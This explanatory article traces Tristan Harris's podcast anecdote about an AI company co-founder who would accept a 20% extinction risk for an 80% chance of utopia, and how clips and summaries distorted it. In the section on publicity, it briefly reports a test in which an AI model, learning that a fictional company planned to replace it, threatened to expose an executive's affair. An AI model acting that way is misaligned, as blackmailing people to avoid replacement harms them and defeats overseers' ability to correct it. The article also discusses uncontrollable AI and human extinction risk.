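# Tristan Harris's story of an AI company co-founder who would risk extinction for utopia

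## What Harris said on The Diary of a CEO and elsewhere

The 80/20 story is an anecdote that Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the technology industry, told on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in the episode of 27 November 2025. According to Harris, a co-founder of a leading AI company was presented with a hypothetical choice that had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating utopia, and said he would accelerate. Harris named neither the man nor the company. The 80/20 bet is the choice described in the story, which people can debate whether or not anyone ever made it.

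AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all the mental work humans do. Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans.

### Harris, Bartlett and the episode

In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Harris says he studied at Stanford and founded a small software company, Apture, which Google bought. At Google, by his account, he joined the Gmail team and wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages about the company's moral responsibility for people's attention. He says he sent it to about 50 friends for comments, and by the next day hundreds of colleagues had it open at once. He then stayed on as a design ethicist, studying how to build products that respect users' attention. Many people know him from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The host of The Great Simplification notes in *TGS 214 Tristan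 Harris Transcript* (2026) that Harris is also co-founder and president of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit.

In an April 2026 episode of the podcast *Making Sense*, Harris says his work on AI began in January 2023, when friends inside the AI companies called to tell him that the race between those companies was out of control (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). He and his co-founder Aza Raskin then interviewed what he describes as the top 100 people in AI and based a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, on the results. On *The Diary of a CEO*, he says that half the people at the AI labs are friends of his, including some "at the very top level". A private remark by a co-founder could plausibly have reached someone with that many contacts.

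Steven Bartlett, who hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, says he also invests in AI. The episode was titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!" Much of it concerned AGI and the incentives to cut corners in developing it, which Fortune (2026) also highlighted when it reported on the conversation in February. The episode runs 143 minutes, according to a listing for The Diary Of A CEO (2025). The 80/20 story takes about 25 seconds, from 27:23 to 27:48 in a second transcript, which the service Cockatoo produced from The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert*.

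### What led up to the story

About seven minutes before Harris told the story, Bartlett asked him whether he had heard worrying private conversations in the industry. Harris said yes and asked what Bartlett had heard. Bartlett replied that he usually heard such talk "one step removed", through an old friend who had been in a room with some chief executive. One friend, a billionaire, believed that even a 5% chance of the bad outcomes was reason enough to stop. He had told Bartlett that friends of his who run AI companies think the chance is much higher than 5% but feel they cannot leave the race.

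Bartlett then asked what motivates the chief executives. Harris called their motivation "almost mythological" and said they want to build a god, own the world economy and get there before someone worse does. To support this, he quoted a friend who had just interviewed many people at the very top of the AI companies. Later in the episode Harris referred to "the quote I read you", so he seems to have had the friend's words in front of him.

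The friend had pressed his interviewees on why they were doing this. He reported that they retreated first into determinism, then into the claim that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and finally into the view that this would be a good thing anyway. He thought their underlying motive was an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever met, along with a half-religious hunch that they would somehow be part of it. He compared it to the thrill of starting a fire: "They feel they'll die either way, so they prefer to light it". Bartlett said he had goosebumps and called this a perfect description of the private conversations.

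Harris added that some of these people expect success to let them live forever, because an AI fluent in "the language of biology" could reverse aging. He told the 80/20 story immediately afterward. That story is distinct from the friend's summary, which generalized about many people and gave no odds. Harris did not say that he got the story from this friend.

### The wording of the story

Harris begins by telling Bartlett that "you and I both know people who've had private conversations". He then turns to a conversation he has "heard from one of the co-founders" at a company he ranks among the most powerful in AI. This could mean that the co-founder told Harris directly, or that Harris heard about a conversation the co-founder had with someone else. "Heard from" suggests a direct source, but the opening remark about acquaintances who have had such conversations suggests an intermediary.

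Later in the same interview, Harris describes a professor who came to believe, after nights of talking to ChatGPT, that he had solved quantum physics. Harris says that a board member of a big AI company "said to me" that this had happened. He is equally clear that the friend's summary was "reported back to me and some friends". He is less clear about how he learned what the co-founder said, so it remains open whether he heard the 80/20 story from the co-founder or from someone else.

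Harris says very little about the man himself. He uses "he" and "one of the co-founders", which need not mean the chief executive or even someone who still works at the company. Harris gives no date or place and doesn't say who else was there.

The next words are "when faced with the idea that what if", so somebody gave the co-founder a scenario with the numbers already in it. He did not estimate extinction risk at 20%, at least not in anything Harris reports, and he might think the true figure is 1% or 50%. If he meant his answer, the highest risk of extinction he would accept in exchange for utopia is at least 20%.

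Harris then stumbles over the figures, speaking of "an 80% or 20% chance that everybody dies". He means 20%, since he gives utopia an 80% chance in the same sentence. After the answer he adds, "Given a 20% chance."

As Harris tells it, the scenario has only two outcomes, death for everyone or a utopia that he doesn't define. He gives no time span and doesn't say what would happen if the co-founder declined to accelerate. How to judge the 80/20 bet, with its 20% risk of extinction, depends heavily on whether the alternative is a safe world or one where a rival builds the same system a year later.

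In Harris's story, the co-founder answers, "I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Only the word "clearly" suggests how readily the co-founder answered. The choice depends on the stated conditions, and Harris doesn't claim that the company ever made a decision on this basis.

### How far to trust the transcripts

Both transcripts are unofficial and contain errors. The Cockatoo version has no speaker names and contains obvious mishearings, such as "both have no people" for "You and I both know people" and "air company" for "AI company". It also omits the phrase about Harris's friends at the very top level, but it keeps hesitations that The Singju Post removed, such as a "you know" before "powerful". The Singju Post names the speakers but often swaps them later in the interview. Its labels around the 80/20 story fit the sense of the exchange, because Harris ends by asking what the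 other man thinks, and the reply is about a friend of Bartlett's.

The two agree on the important words. Both include the stumble over 80 and 20, the verb "accelerate", the word "utopia" and the trailing "Given a 20% chance."

The Singju Post transcript puts the co-founder's answer in quotation marks, while the Cockatoo transcript does not. Whether to use them was the transcriber's decision. Harris said "he said" and then spoke in the first person, which people do both when they remember a sentence exactly and when they are giving the gist of it. It is safest to describe the answer as Harris's rendering of what the co-founder said.

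### What followed in the interview

Bartlett said, "It's crazy." Harris immediately objected that nobody gets to make such a choice for him and his family. He said six people were deciding for 8 billion, and "we didn't consent" to that. He did not list the six. His objection doesn't depend on the conversation having happened, because it concerns who may take such a risk. He added that the companies get away with this only because most people don't know what is going on, and asked Bartlett for his view.

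Bartlett replied that "the 80/20% thing" was "almost verbatim" what a very successful friend had told him about a talk with "the founder of maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Bartlett was shocked that the founder had said it in "such a blasé way". He did not repeat the odds or the answer in his own words. Neither man asked whether their accounts came from the same conversation, so it is unclear how much Bartlett's account supports Harris's.

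Bartlett first described the co-founder's manner as casual. Harris, who had not mentioned tone until then, agreed at once and said this was what he had heard too. He called the tone matter of fact and acted it out: "I would do the, I would take the, I'd roll the dice." The false starts suggest that Harris was improvising to convey the attitude, so the line about dice should not count as a second quotation from the co-founder.

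Harris then said that Elon Musk had given "the same number" in public, and offered a theory of why the threat of extinction fails to deter the people in charge. He imagined three outcomes from the point of view of a company head. If the AI is both aligned, meaning that it does not harm humanity, and controllable, its builder becomes "God and emperor of the world". If it is aligned but not controllable, it runs the world, which the builder may find tolerable. If it is neither, everyone dies, but the builder has still created the "digital God" that replaced humanity. In a nuclear standoff, both sides have a reason to negotiate because each knows that the other dreads the same worst case. Harris fears that some AI leaders do not dread their worst case enough to have that reason.

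That is an interpretation, and the 80/20 story supports it less than the story's place in the conversation suggests. The co-founder, as Harris quotes him, was drawn by the utopia, and nothing in his answer shows that he would find consolation in the 20% chance of extinction.

### Whether Harris told it again

No second telling by Harris has surfaced, from before November 2025 or since. What does recur is the theme, with different numbers or none.

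The Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link* transcribes an earlier NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, in which the risk figure came from a survey of AI researchers. Nearly half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Raskin asked the interviewer, Lester Holt, to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" said Holt. In this analogy the engineers estimate the risk and the passenger decides whether to take it, whereas in the 80/20 story a builder decides for everyone.

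Harris came closest to repeating the story on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, in an episode that The Singju Post (2026) dates to 2 April. "You and I probably both talk to people" at the top of the tech industry, he told the host, Chris Williamson, much as he had told Bartlett. He saw "a death wish" there, meaning that these people are "willing to roll the dice". In the first half of the conversation, which includes this remark, he mentions neither a co-founder nor 80/20 odds. He also gives a different motive. These leaders gamble because they think AI is inevitable and trust themselves more than their rivals, whereas the co-founder in the 80/20 story simply wanted the utopia.

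The *Making Sense* conversation of 10 April 2026 does not contain the story. Tristan Harris says in it that AI leaders "subconsciously have pre-accepted" the end of the world, which is his interpretation of their psychology rather than a choice they stated. When the host, Sam Harris, asks what probability someone in charge of an AI company would give for destroying everything, Tristan Harris answers "between 10 and 20%". That is an estimate of the risk, unlike odds supplied as part of a question. He also says he has heard that 20% of the staff at the AI company Anthropic would want to pause development. He introduces that figure by saying that one always has to "protect people's sources", which may be why he named nobody on *The Diary of a CEO* either.

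| Date | Programme and speaker | Odds | Answer or remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | NBC, Raskin | At least 10%, from a survey of researchers | Comparison with boarding an aeroplane |
| 27 November 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO*, Harris | 20% extinction, 80% utopia | A co-founder "would clearly accelerate" |
| 27 November 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO*, Bartlett | "80/20", not spelled out | "Almost verbatim" what a friend had told him |
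| 2 April 2026 | *Modern Wisdom*, Harris | None | Leaders are "willing to roll the dice" |
| 10 April 2026 | *Making Sense*, Harris | 10 to 20%, as the leaders' own estimate | Leaders have "pre-accepted" the end of the world |

Harris's wording can't be checked against a second telling of the story, and the way he quotes a public remark by Musk is a reason to be careful with it. On *The Diary of a CEO*, right after mentioning an interview with Joe Rogan, he quotes Musk as saying "I'd prefer to be there when it happens". On *Making Sense* he quotes the remark as "I'd rather be around to see it than to not" and places it at "the Cannes Film Festival or something in France". The meaning is the same in both versions, but the wording differs, and apparently so does the setting. The co-founder's wording may have changed in the same way before Harris repeated it to Bartlett.

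Another telling may still turn up, since Harris often speaks in public. He has also appeared on GZERO World, and in October 2026 he was promoting a documentary in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He argued there that the race will change once competitors fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other.

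## How clips, headlines and summaries changed the story

Harris seems to have told the 80/20 story in public only once, in the middle of an episode that lasts almost two and a half hours. Many people will have come across it, or the conversation around it, in someone else's shorter version. The programme itself made the first of these by opening the episode with a trailer cut from the interview.

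### The trailer

The trailer runs a little under two minutes and leaves out the 80/20 story, but it uses lines from the conversation around the story, rearranged.

The trailer moves Harris's complaint that "we didn't consent" to six people deciding for 8 billion. In the interview, he says this straight after the story, so his phrase "that decision" means the gamble the co-founder would take. In the trailer, the line follows a remark about the private conversations of AI companies and "which world we're heading to", so "that decision" means the general direction of AI. A viewer of the trailer can't tell that Harris was reacting to one man's answer.

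A second edit changes more by joining two remarks made more than seven minutes apart in the interview. About a minute into the episode, according to the Cockatoo transcript of The Diary Of A CEO, Harris warns against letting companies race because they fear that whoever doesn't build the technology first will lose and be "forever a slave to their future". The next words are "And they feel they'll die either way", followed by the line about starting a fire to see what happens. The slave remark is Harris's impression of how AI leaders think about their rivals, while the remark about dying comes from his friend's summary, which Harris was passing on.

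Joining them changes the motive for lighting the fire. The friend thought these people would light it for the thrill and because they longed to meet a superior intelligence. In the trailer, they seem to light it out of desperation, for fear of losing to a competitor. The trailer also leaves out the friend, so "they" now seems to mean the companies, and Harris appears to be stating on his own authority what the friend had concluded from a round of interviews.

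The wording also differs. The friend's version ends with people who "prefer to light it", where "it" is the fire mentioned in the previous sentence, while the trailer has "light the fire". An editor may have changed the phrase so that it made sense alone, or Harris may have repeated the thought elsewhere in the episode. Either way, the trailer is a poor source for the friend's words, and an editor, not Harris, chose the order of its sentences.

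### How the trailer became a quotation

At least two websites then printed the joined passage as continuous speech. StationLM's page for The Diary Of A CEO lists it among the episode's quotations, attributes it to Harris and places it "Mid-episode". Another site has an anonymous summary of The Diary Of A CEO that includes a longer version. A chatbot apparently wrote that summary, because its list of quotations begins "Okay, here are 5 direct quotes from the transcript". The first three quotations all come from the trailer, in the order they play.

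Both sites copied the words more or less correctly, but they treated a montage as something Harris said in one go. This is an easy mistake to make when a transcript doesn't name speakers or mark cuts.

StationLM starts its quotation at "If I don't build it first", leaving out the words "because of the belief that", which show that Harris is describing how other people think. Without them, Harris, a critic of the AI race, seems to say that he is afraid of losing it. The site also presents the episode's title as a quotation from Harris and gives its location as "Episode title/opening", although he doesn't say it in the opening.

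### The clip and its summary

*The REAL Reason No One Knows What’s Coming With AI* is an excerpt from the same interview on The Diary Of CEO's clips channel. The website Summyt has published a summary of the clip with a time for each topic, from which readers can work out what the clip contains.

The clip seems to be one uncut stretch of the interview. Harris compares AGI with the ring of power at 4:09 in the clip and 17:17 in the episode, Bartlett asks about private conversations at 6:50 and 19:58, and the reaction to the 80/20 story comes at 14:40 and 27:48. The gap is 13 minutes and 8 seconds each time. The clip includes the friend's summary, the 80/20 story with its "what if", and Bartlett's reply. Its title mentions none of these, but people who watched the clip probably heard the exchange much as it happened.

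Summyt's summary reads, "Many tech leaders express a willingness to gamble with AI's future". It leaves out the co-founder, the odds and Bartlett's reply.

The quotations in that summary are unreliable too. Summyt quotes Harris as speaking of "an emotional desire to create an intelligent entity" new to the Earth. In the interview, Harris said AI leaders were building an entity that had never existed before, and the friend said they had an emotional desire to meet one. Summyt merged the two remarks into one quotation.

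Harris's habit of speaking as other people also caused confusion here. When he explains why Elon Musk joined the AI race, he speaks as Musk, saying "I tried to deny it" and "so I have to go". Summyt prints these lines as a quotation and explains that "the speaker reflects on the internal struggle", so a reader could easily conclude that Harris himself had given up resisting. The co-founder's answer, which Harris also delivers in the first person, could be misread in the same way.

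No page showing a clip of the story on X, TikTok or Instagram has been found. Shorter versions may exist, but it is unknown whether they leave out the question or Bartlett's reply.

### From a hypothetical to a forecast

The online outlet UNILAD Tech covered the interview on 28 November 2025, the day after the episode came out. According to its headline, Harris "reveals shocking chances 'everyone dies'". But the 20% was part of the hypothetical, not Harris's estimate. The headline also slightly misquotes the transcripts, which have "everybody dies". The article itself quotes the hypothetical, so its readers can see the headline's mistake, but anyone who saw only the headline would think Harris had announced a probability of human extinction.

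The programme's own publicity also made Harris's warnings firmer. In a blurb on Black Country Radio's page for The Diary Of A CEO, Harris "warns it will blackmail humans, hack democracy, and threaten jobs…by 2027". The blackmail example comes from tests. About 39 minutes into the interview, Harris describes an AI model that reads the emails of "a fictional AI company", learns that the company plans to replace it, and threatens to expose an executive's affair. The trailer leaves out the word "fictional", and in the anonymous summary the AI model Claude simply "blackmailed an executive".

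Headlines also shortened the timeline. When Bartlett asked whether AGI would arrive, Harris answered that most people in the industry expect it in two to ten years. The episode's title, "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", fits only the near end of that range. *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune in February, described the same interview. Its full headline adds the condition "if left unchecked", which UNILAD Tech's headline lacked.

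### One co-founder becomes many leaders

The most common change is to replace the one person in Harris's story with a group. The Singju Post does this in the introduction to its transcript of *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), an episode of The Diary Of A CEO. Video Highlight's notes and Spoken Goods' page on The Diary Of A CEO do the same. The table compares the three sites' accounts of who would take the risk, and why, with Harris's.

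| Version | Who accepts the risk | Odds | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris in the interview | One co-founder | 20% extinction, 80% utopia | Utopia |
| The Singju Post's introduction | "a tiny group of CEOs" | None | Not stated |
| StationLM | "some" AI company leaders | None | "potential godlike power" |
| Anonymous summary | "Some leaders" | 20% extinction, 80% utopia | Utopia, and "their vision" |
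| Summyt | "Many tech leaders" | None | "utopian possibilities" |
| Video Highlight | "Some" tech leaders | None | Utopia |
| Spoken Goods | Chief executives of top AI companies | None | Not to lose to someone worse |

The plural has some basis in the interview. Harris himself spoke of six people. The friend's summary was about "a lot of the tech people" he had talked to, but it gave no odds. Bartlett's billionaire friend said that several heads of AI companies put the danger well above 5%, but he described them as feeling trapped in a race, not as glad to take the gamble. The exchange links at most three people to anything like 80/20 odds: the co-founder in Harris's story, the founder in Bartlett's account (who may be the same man) and Elon Musk, who Harris said gave "the same number" in public.

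The Singju Post's introduction also calls the co-founder a chief executive, a title Harris never gave him. That could mislead anyone trying to identify him, because many co-founders have never run their companies. The introduction then contrasts what these executives accept in private with what they sell in public, "only abundance and hype". Bartlett said something similar but milder when he spoke of a "public bias towards the abundance part". The Singju Post presents the stronger version as part of Harris's warning.

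### An answer becomes a plan

In Harris's story, the co-founder says what he would do under stated conditions. The Singju Post describes chief executives who already "accept serious extinction risks" and are driving the race. StationLM's summary says some leaders treat such risks as "acceptable trade-offs". Both present his conditional answer as a policy that companies are already carrying out. Harris's account of the conversation contains no evidence of such a policy, though there might be evidence in how the companies behave.

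The Spoken Goods summary departs furthest from the story. It says the executives see extinction "as preferable to losing the race" to someone worse. The 80/20 story doesn't mention a rival, so it doesn't show whether the co-founder would prefer extinction to losing. It shows only that he would accept a 20% risk of extinction for an 80% chance of utopia.

Spoken Goods probably drew on other parts of the interview. Harris said that AI leaders fear becoming slaves to a rival's future, and he suggested that a company head might take some pride in having built the machine that replaced humanity. Those are his interpretations of how such people think, but the summary presents its account as a fact about them, without the word "some" that softens most of the other versions.

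### Who heard what from whom

Hearsay is a report of what someone said, given by a person who did not hear it. Bartlett got his account from a friend, so it is plainly hearsay, and Harris's may be too. Summaries of such accounts tend to leave out one of the people in the chain.

Video Highlight's notes leave the founder out of Bartlett's account. According to the notes, "a successful entrepreneur" had voiced similar worries to Bartlett about an 80/20 risk. This entrepreneur is Bartlett's friend, who was repeating what the founder had said. The notes then mention "a casual acceptance of high-stakes risks", which was the founder's attitude in the interview but now seems to be the friend's. As a result, Bartlett seems to have heard the remark directly from the person who made it.

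The anonymous summary garbles a different secondhand story. It describes the board member who told Harris about the professor and quantum physics as "the co-founder of a big AI company", and muddles whose husband the professor was. A reader looking for clues to the man in the 80/20 story would find a co-founder who has nothing to do with it.

### Which versions stayed close

None of the three sites that picked out quotations chose the co-founder's answer. StationLM and the anonymous summary both chose Harris's objection to it, the line about six people.

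The body of the UNILAD Tech article was more accurate because it kept the hypothetical. Shortform, which sells summaries of books and podcasts, was also more accurate. In the free preview of its guide to The Diary Of A CEO, it calls the story "an anecdote about a tech company co-founder", which keeps him a single person and makes clear that Harris was telling a story about someone else. "Tech company" is a little loose for an AI company, and the preview stops before the odds. The anonymous summary had faults, but it got the odds right, and its wording, "would gamble", kept the choice hypothetical.

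Angelo's Fortune article leaves the story out. It quotes Harris on the "competitive logic" that pushes companies to cut corners, a remark he made about two minutes before he brought up the co-founder. The article then turns to jobs and regulation. An anecdote about the odds of extinction had no obvious place in an article about the labour market, so the omission does not necessarily mean that Angelo doubted it.

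## Whether the conversation can be verified

Harris gave too few details for anyone outside the conversation to check the 80/20 story directly. Readers can still trace how it reached him and check how accurately he repeats public remarks and figures.

### Two chains of testimony

The wording of the remark depends on Harris's memory, and also on an acquaintance's if Harris heard it secondhand. His introduction to the story fits either possibility. His reply to Bartlett a few moments later slightly suggests that he heard it secondhand. When Bartlett described the founder's casual tone, Harris answered "that's what I had heard in this particular situation", according to The Singju Post. Someone who had been in the room would more naturally describe how the man spoke. But Harris then did just that by acting out the line about rolling the dice, so the phrase is weak evidence that he wasn't there.

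Bartlett's source is clearer. The founder spoke to a friend, who told Bartlett, so the account is "one step removed", like most of the private talk Bartlett hears.

| Link | Harris's account | Bartlett's account |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies | The founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world" |
| Person who heard him | Harris, or someone who told Harris | A successful friend of Bartlett's |
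| Person who told the audience | Harris | Bartlett |

### How much Bartlett's account adds

Bartlett's friend would independently corroborate Harris's story if both the friend and Harris (or Harris's informant) had heard the founder directly. But Harris said when he began the story that he and Bartlett know some of the same people. One person may have told both men about the same conversation, in which case Bartlett's account would not be independent support for Harris's.

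How much a second report adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener starts with even odds that the conversation took place roughly as Harris told it, and each report is three times as likely if it did as if it didn't. Two independent reports each multiply the odds by 3, giving 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. If both reports come from one source, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

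A listener who can't tell whether two reports are independent or share a source should end up with a ratio closer to 3 than to 9. If a true story produces a report 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, the ratio for a single report is 3. Two independent reports then turn up together 36% of the time if the story is true and 4% if it is false, a ratio of 9. With a shared source, the figures stay at 60% and 20%. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 48% and 12%, a ratio of 4. The possibility of a shared source lowers the ratio this much because it makes two false reports much more likely to agree.

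It is also possible that two founders gave similar answers on separate occasions. Bartlett's account would then support the wider claim that some AI founders think this way, but it would not confirm the conversation Harris described.

Bartlett spoke second, which weakens his account further. When Harris asked him earlier about private talk in the industry, he mentioned the billionaire's 5% but not the 80/20 odds. The other conversation may not have come to mind. Hearing Harris's figures may also have made a vaguer memory seem like a close match. If Bartlett's report is only 1.5 times as likely when the story is true, two fully independent reports give 4.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. In Bartlett's favour, Harris hadn't mentioned the friend or the offhand manner, so Bartlett can't have picked up those details from him.

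The matching odds are less striking than they sound, because well-known AI figures give similar odds in public, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Anyone making up a hypothetical about AI might choose 20%, so two unrelated conversations could easily share the number.

### Missing details and the trouble with denials

Bartlett leaves out the same details as Harris: the speaker's name, his company, the date, the place and any other witnesses. Neither man mentions a recording or a note made at the time. The date matters because the question would have been hypothetical ten years ago, when AGI looked remote, but a co-founder answering it in 2025 might soon have faced a version of the choice.

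Harris has good reasons to leave out the name. A person who repeats a private remark can lose a job or a friend, and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Harris also relies on insiders for information, and they would stop giving it to him if he exposed them.

Anonymity doesn't explain all the gaps, though. Harris could say whether he heard the answer himself, and roughly when, without identifying the man. He and Bartlett could also compare their sources in private and tell the audience whether they had described the same conversation. That would resolve most of the doubt about whether their accounts are independent. Before printing a claim like this, a newspaper would normally want an editor to know the source and a reporter to ask the company for comment. On air, Bartlett didn't ask Harris where the story came from.

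The lack of a name also makes the story very hard to deny. AI companies often have several co-founders, some of whom have left, and a spokesperson can't vouch for every private conversation they had. A co-founder who publicly denied being the person in the story would mostly draw attention to himself and leave the others under suspicion. The co-founder in the story might also have answered lightly and forgotten the conversation. The companies would therefore likely stay silent whether the story is true or false, so their silence shouldn't count as an admission.

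### The survey of AI researchers

Harris's other claims give some idea of how reliable he is. In their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, he and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences and received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

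Three of its questions bear on the claim. In the broadest, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). 48% of them gave the worst outcome at least 10%. The median was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero.

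The other two questions went to random subsets of respondents. For one, 149 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%. For the other, 162 people estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median estimate was 10%.

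Harris and Raskin's claim matches the question about control. If the median is 10%, at least half of those 162 people answered 10% or more. But they left out disempowerment, which covers futures where people survive but have no say over what happens. They also used the question with the highest median. That median was higher than the one for extinction from AI in general, even though extinction from losing control of AI is only one form of that and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise between the two random groups, or may come from the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific, vivid scenario more probable than the general case that includes it.

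Several points support their version. The survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace (2023), guesses in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that many people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction-level disasters in mind, because the narrower questions produced similar medians. She also argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some questions have few answers because AI Impacts showed each question to a random share of respondents, not because people skipped them. Those respondents can represent the rest. With 162 answers, the usual margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points either way.

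The larger doubt is that worried researchers might have been more likely to reply, since 83% of those invited never did. Most of Grace's evidence on this comes from the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. Her invitation did not mention risk, and people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in that edition gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is near the top of the range.

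Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without saying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is still important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Van Erven's objection is a reason to doubt the estimates, but it doesn't show that Harris and Raskin misreported them, although they did report a real result in its most alarming form.

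### Musk's remark about being there

In one interview, Harris linked Elon Musk's remark about wanting to be present for the worst case to Joe Rogan's show, and in another he linked it to "the Cannes Film Festival or something in France."

The interview did take place in France, but the event was Cannes Lions, an advertising festival. *Elon Musk told advertisers to go f\*\*\* themselves last year* (Wagner and Berthelot, 2024) dates Musk's appearance to 19 June 2024. Mark Read, then head of the advertising group WPP, interviewed him on stage. The trade site LBBOnline quotes Musk on how he reconciles himself to a bad outcome. He imagined that "we're going to be annihilated", asked himself whether he would want to be around to see it, and answered "probably yes". According to MediaPost, he also said in the interview that AI had an 80% chance of being good for humanity and a 20% chance of leading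 to something terrible. He called his attitude "fatalism".

So Harris was right about the substance and the odds. He may also have been right about Rogan, since Musk has made the point more than once. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk made a similar remark at the July 2025 launch of his chatbot Grok 4, when he also said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind.

But Harris changed the tone. At Cannes, Musk was describing how he lives with a possibility that worries him. In Harris's version, Musk "decided" that he would prefer to be there, which sounds like a reason for joining the race, and Harris called it a way of "justifying racing to our collective suicide". On *Making Sense* (transcript by The Singju Post, 2026), Harris also imagined Musk wanting "my god" to be the one that took over, which goes beyond anything in the Cannes remark.

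### The Thiel clip and other retellings

In April 2026 Chris Williamson, host of the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, challenged Harris on one of these anecdotes. Harris had told him that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel "stutters for 17 seconds" when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asks him whether the human species should survive. Williamson remembered the clip making "complete sense" in context, because Thiel had been talking about human suffering and whether people should go on enduring it.

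They played the clip with a couple of minutes from before it. Douthat says he thinks Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, then remarks on how long Thiel is hesitating. Thiel wavers at first, but when Douthat asks him directly whether the human race should survive, he says yes and adds that he would also like to "radically solve these problems". Williamson then said, "I may have misremembered", and told Harris several times that he was right.

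Harris had described the hesitation fairly, and the context did not explain it away, though Williamson had expected it to. But Harris had left out Thiel's answer, which was yes. The transcript by The Singju Post (2026) also mislabels the voices in the clip as Harris and Williamson, so a careless reader could think that Harris was the one who hesitated over human survival.

Harris is less reliable with numbers. On *Modern Wisdom* he said that Meta was building a data centre "almost the size of Manhattan". Williamson looked it up during the conversation and read out that it would be four times the size of Central Park, or roughly a quarter of Manhattan. Harris also described on both podcasts how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a question about data centres' energy use by saying that it takes a lot of resources to raise a human too. On *Modern Wisdom*, Harris had Altman say that this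 takes 20 years, but on *Making Sense*, released eight days later, he gave the figure as 10.

In Harris's defence, he was speaking without a script for hours at a time, and he often signals doubt, as he did with "or something in France". He told Williamson's audience that someone could look up the data centre. The survey claim, the Musk remark and the Thiel anecdote each have a real source close to what he reported. He does not seem to make things up, but his changes mostly make a story starker, and his figures vary.

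If the 80/20 story follows the same pattern, a co-founder probably did say something like this, but the exact odds and the word "clearly" are less certain. Even this may overstate the story's reliability, because Harris could rewatch the Thiel clip but may have heard the co-founder's answer only once, from somebody else.

### Other accounts of private talk

A week after Harris's episode, Bartlett released an interview with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell describes a conversation with the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom he doesn't name either. The executive saw two possibilities, a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, caused for instance by someone using AI to engineer a pandemic, or a much worse disaster in which humans lose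 control altogether. He considered the first the best case because it would push governments to regulate. Russell says the executive had already asked governments to do so and they had refused.

Russell's account is easier to assess than Harris's because he says plainly that he was in the conversation and that the man runs the company. The executive he describes wanted someone to stop him, and Russell says the chief executives he has talked to feel unable to leave the race because investors would replace them. The co-founder in the 80/20 story sounds eager by comparison. Both men might exist, at different companies or at the same one.

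What Bartlett said in that episode fits Russell's picture better than Harris's. He told Russell that people very close to the AI companies had shocked him in private, because they often know the risks but carry on, feeling that nothing can be done. He described resignation, and in that exchange he didn't mention a founder who would happily take 80/20 odds. He may have had several such conversations in mind, so this doesn't contradict what he told Harris, but it suggests that the blasé founder was not the only kind of AI leader he had heard about.

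The journalist Jasmine Sun has investigated the question more systematically. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies, at length and off the record, about their hopes and fears for AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea. Many expected mass job losses within a few years, and some thought the technology might kill everyone, but they kept building it.

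Sun also heard more extreme views. At one workshop, a man told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than that "the monkeys are still running the show", using "monkeys" to mean humans. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. These remarks resemble what the friend's summary said about digital life replacing biological life.

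Like Harris, Sun withholds names, so nobody can check her quotations with the speakers. But she heard them herself, and she put the same questions to many people, so she can say how common an attitude is. She does not think most people inside the AI companies are indifferent to human control. Her interviews make it more believable that someone in the industry would answer as Harris's co-founder did, though nobody she describes was offered the same choice.

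## What AI leaders say openly about such odds, and whether the bet is defensible

AI leaders often publicly mention odds like those in the 80/20 story. When they do, they are almost always estimating how likely a catastrophe is or explaining why they build AI despite the danger. The co-founder, by contrast, reportedly said how much risk he would accept.

### Estimates of the risk

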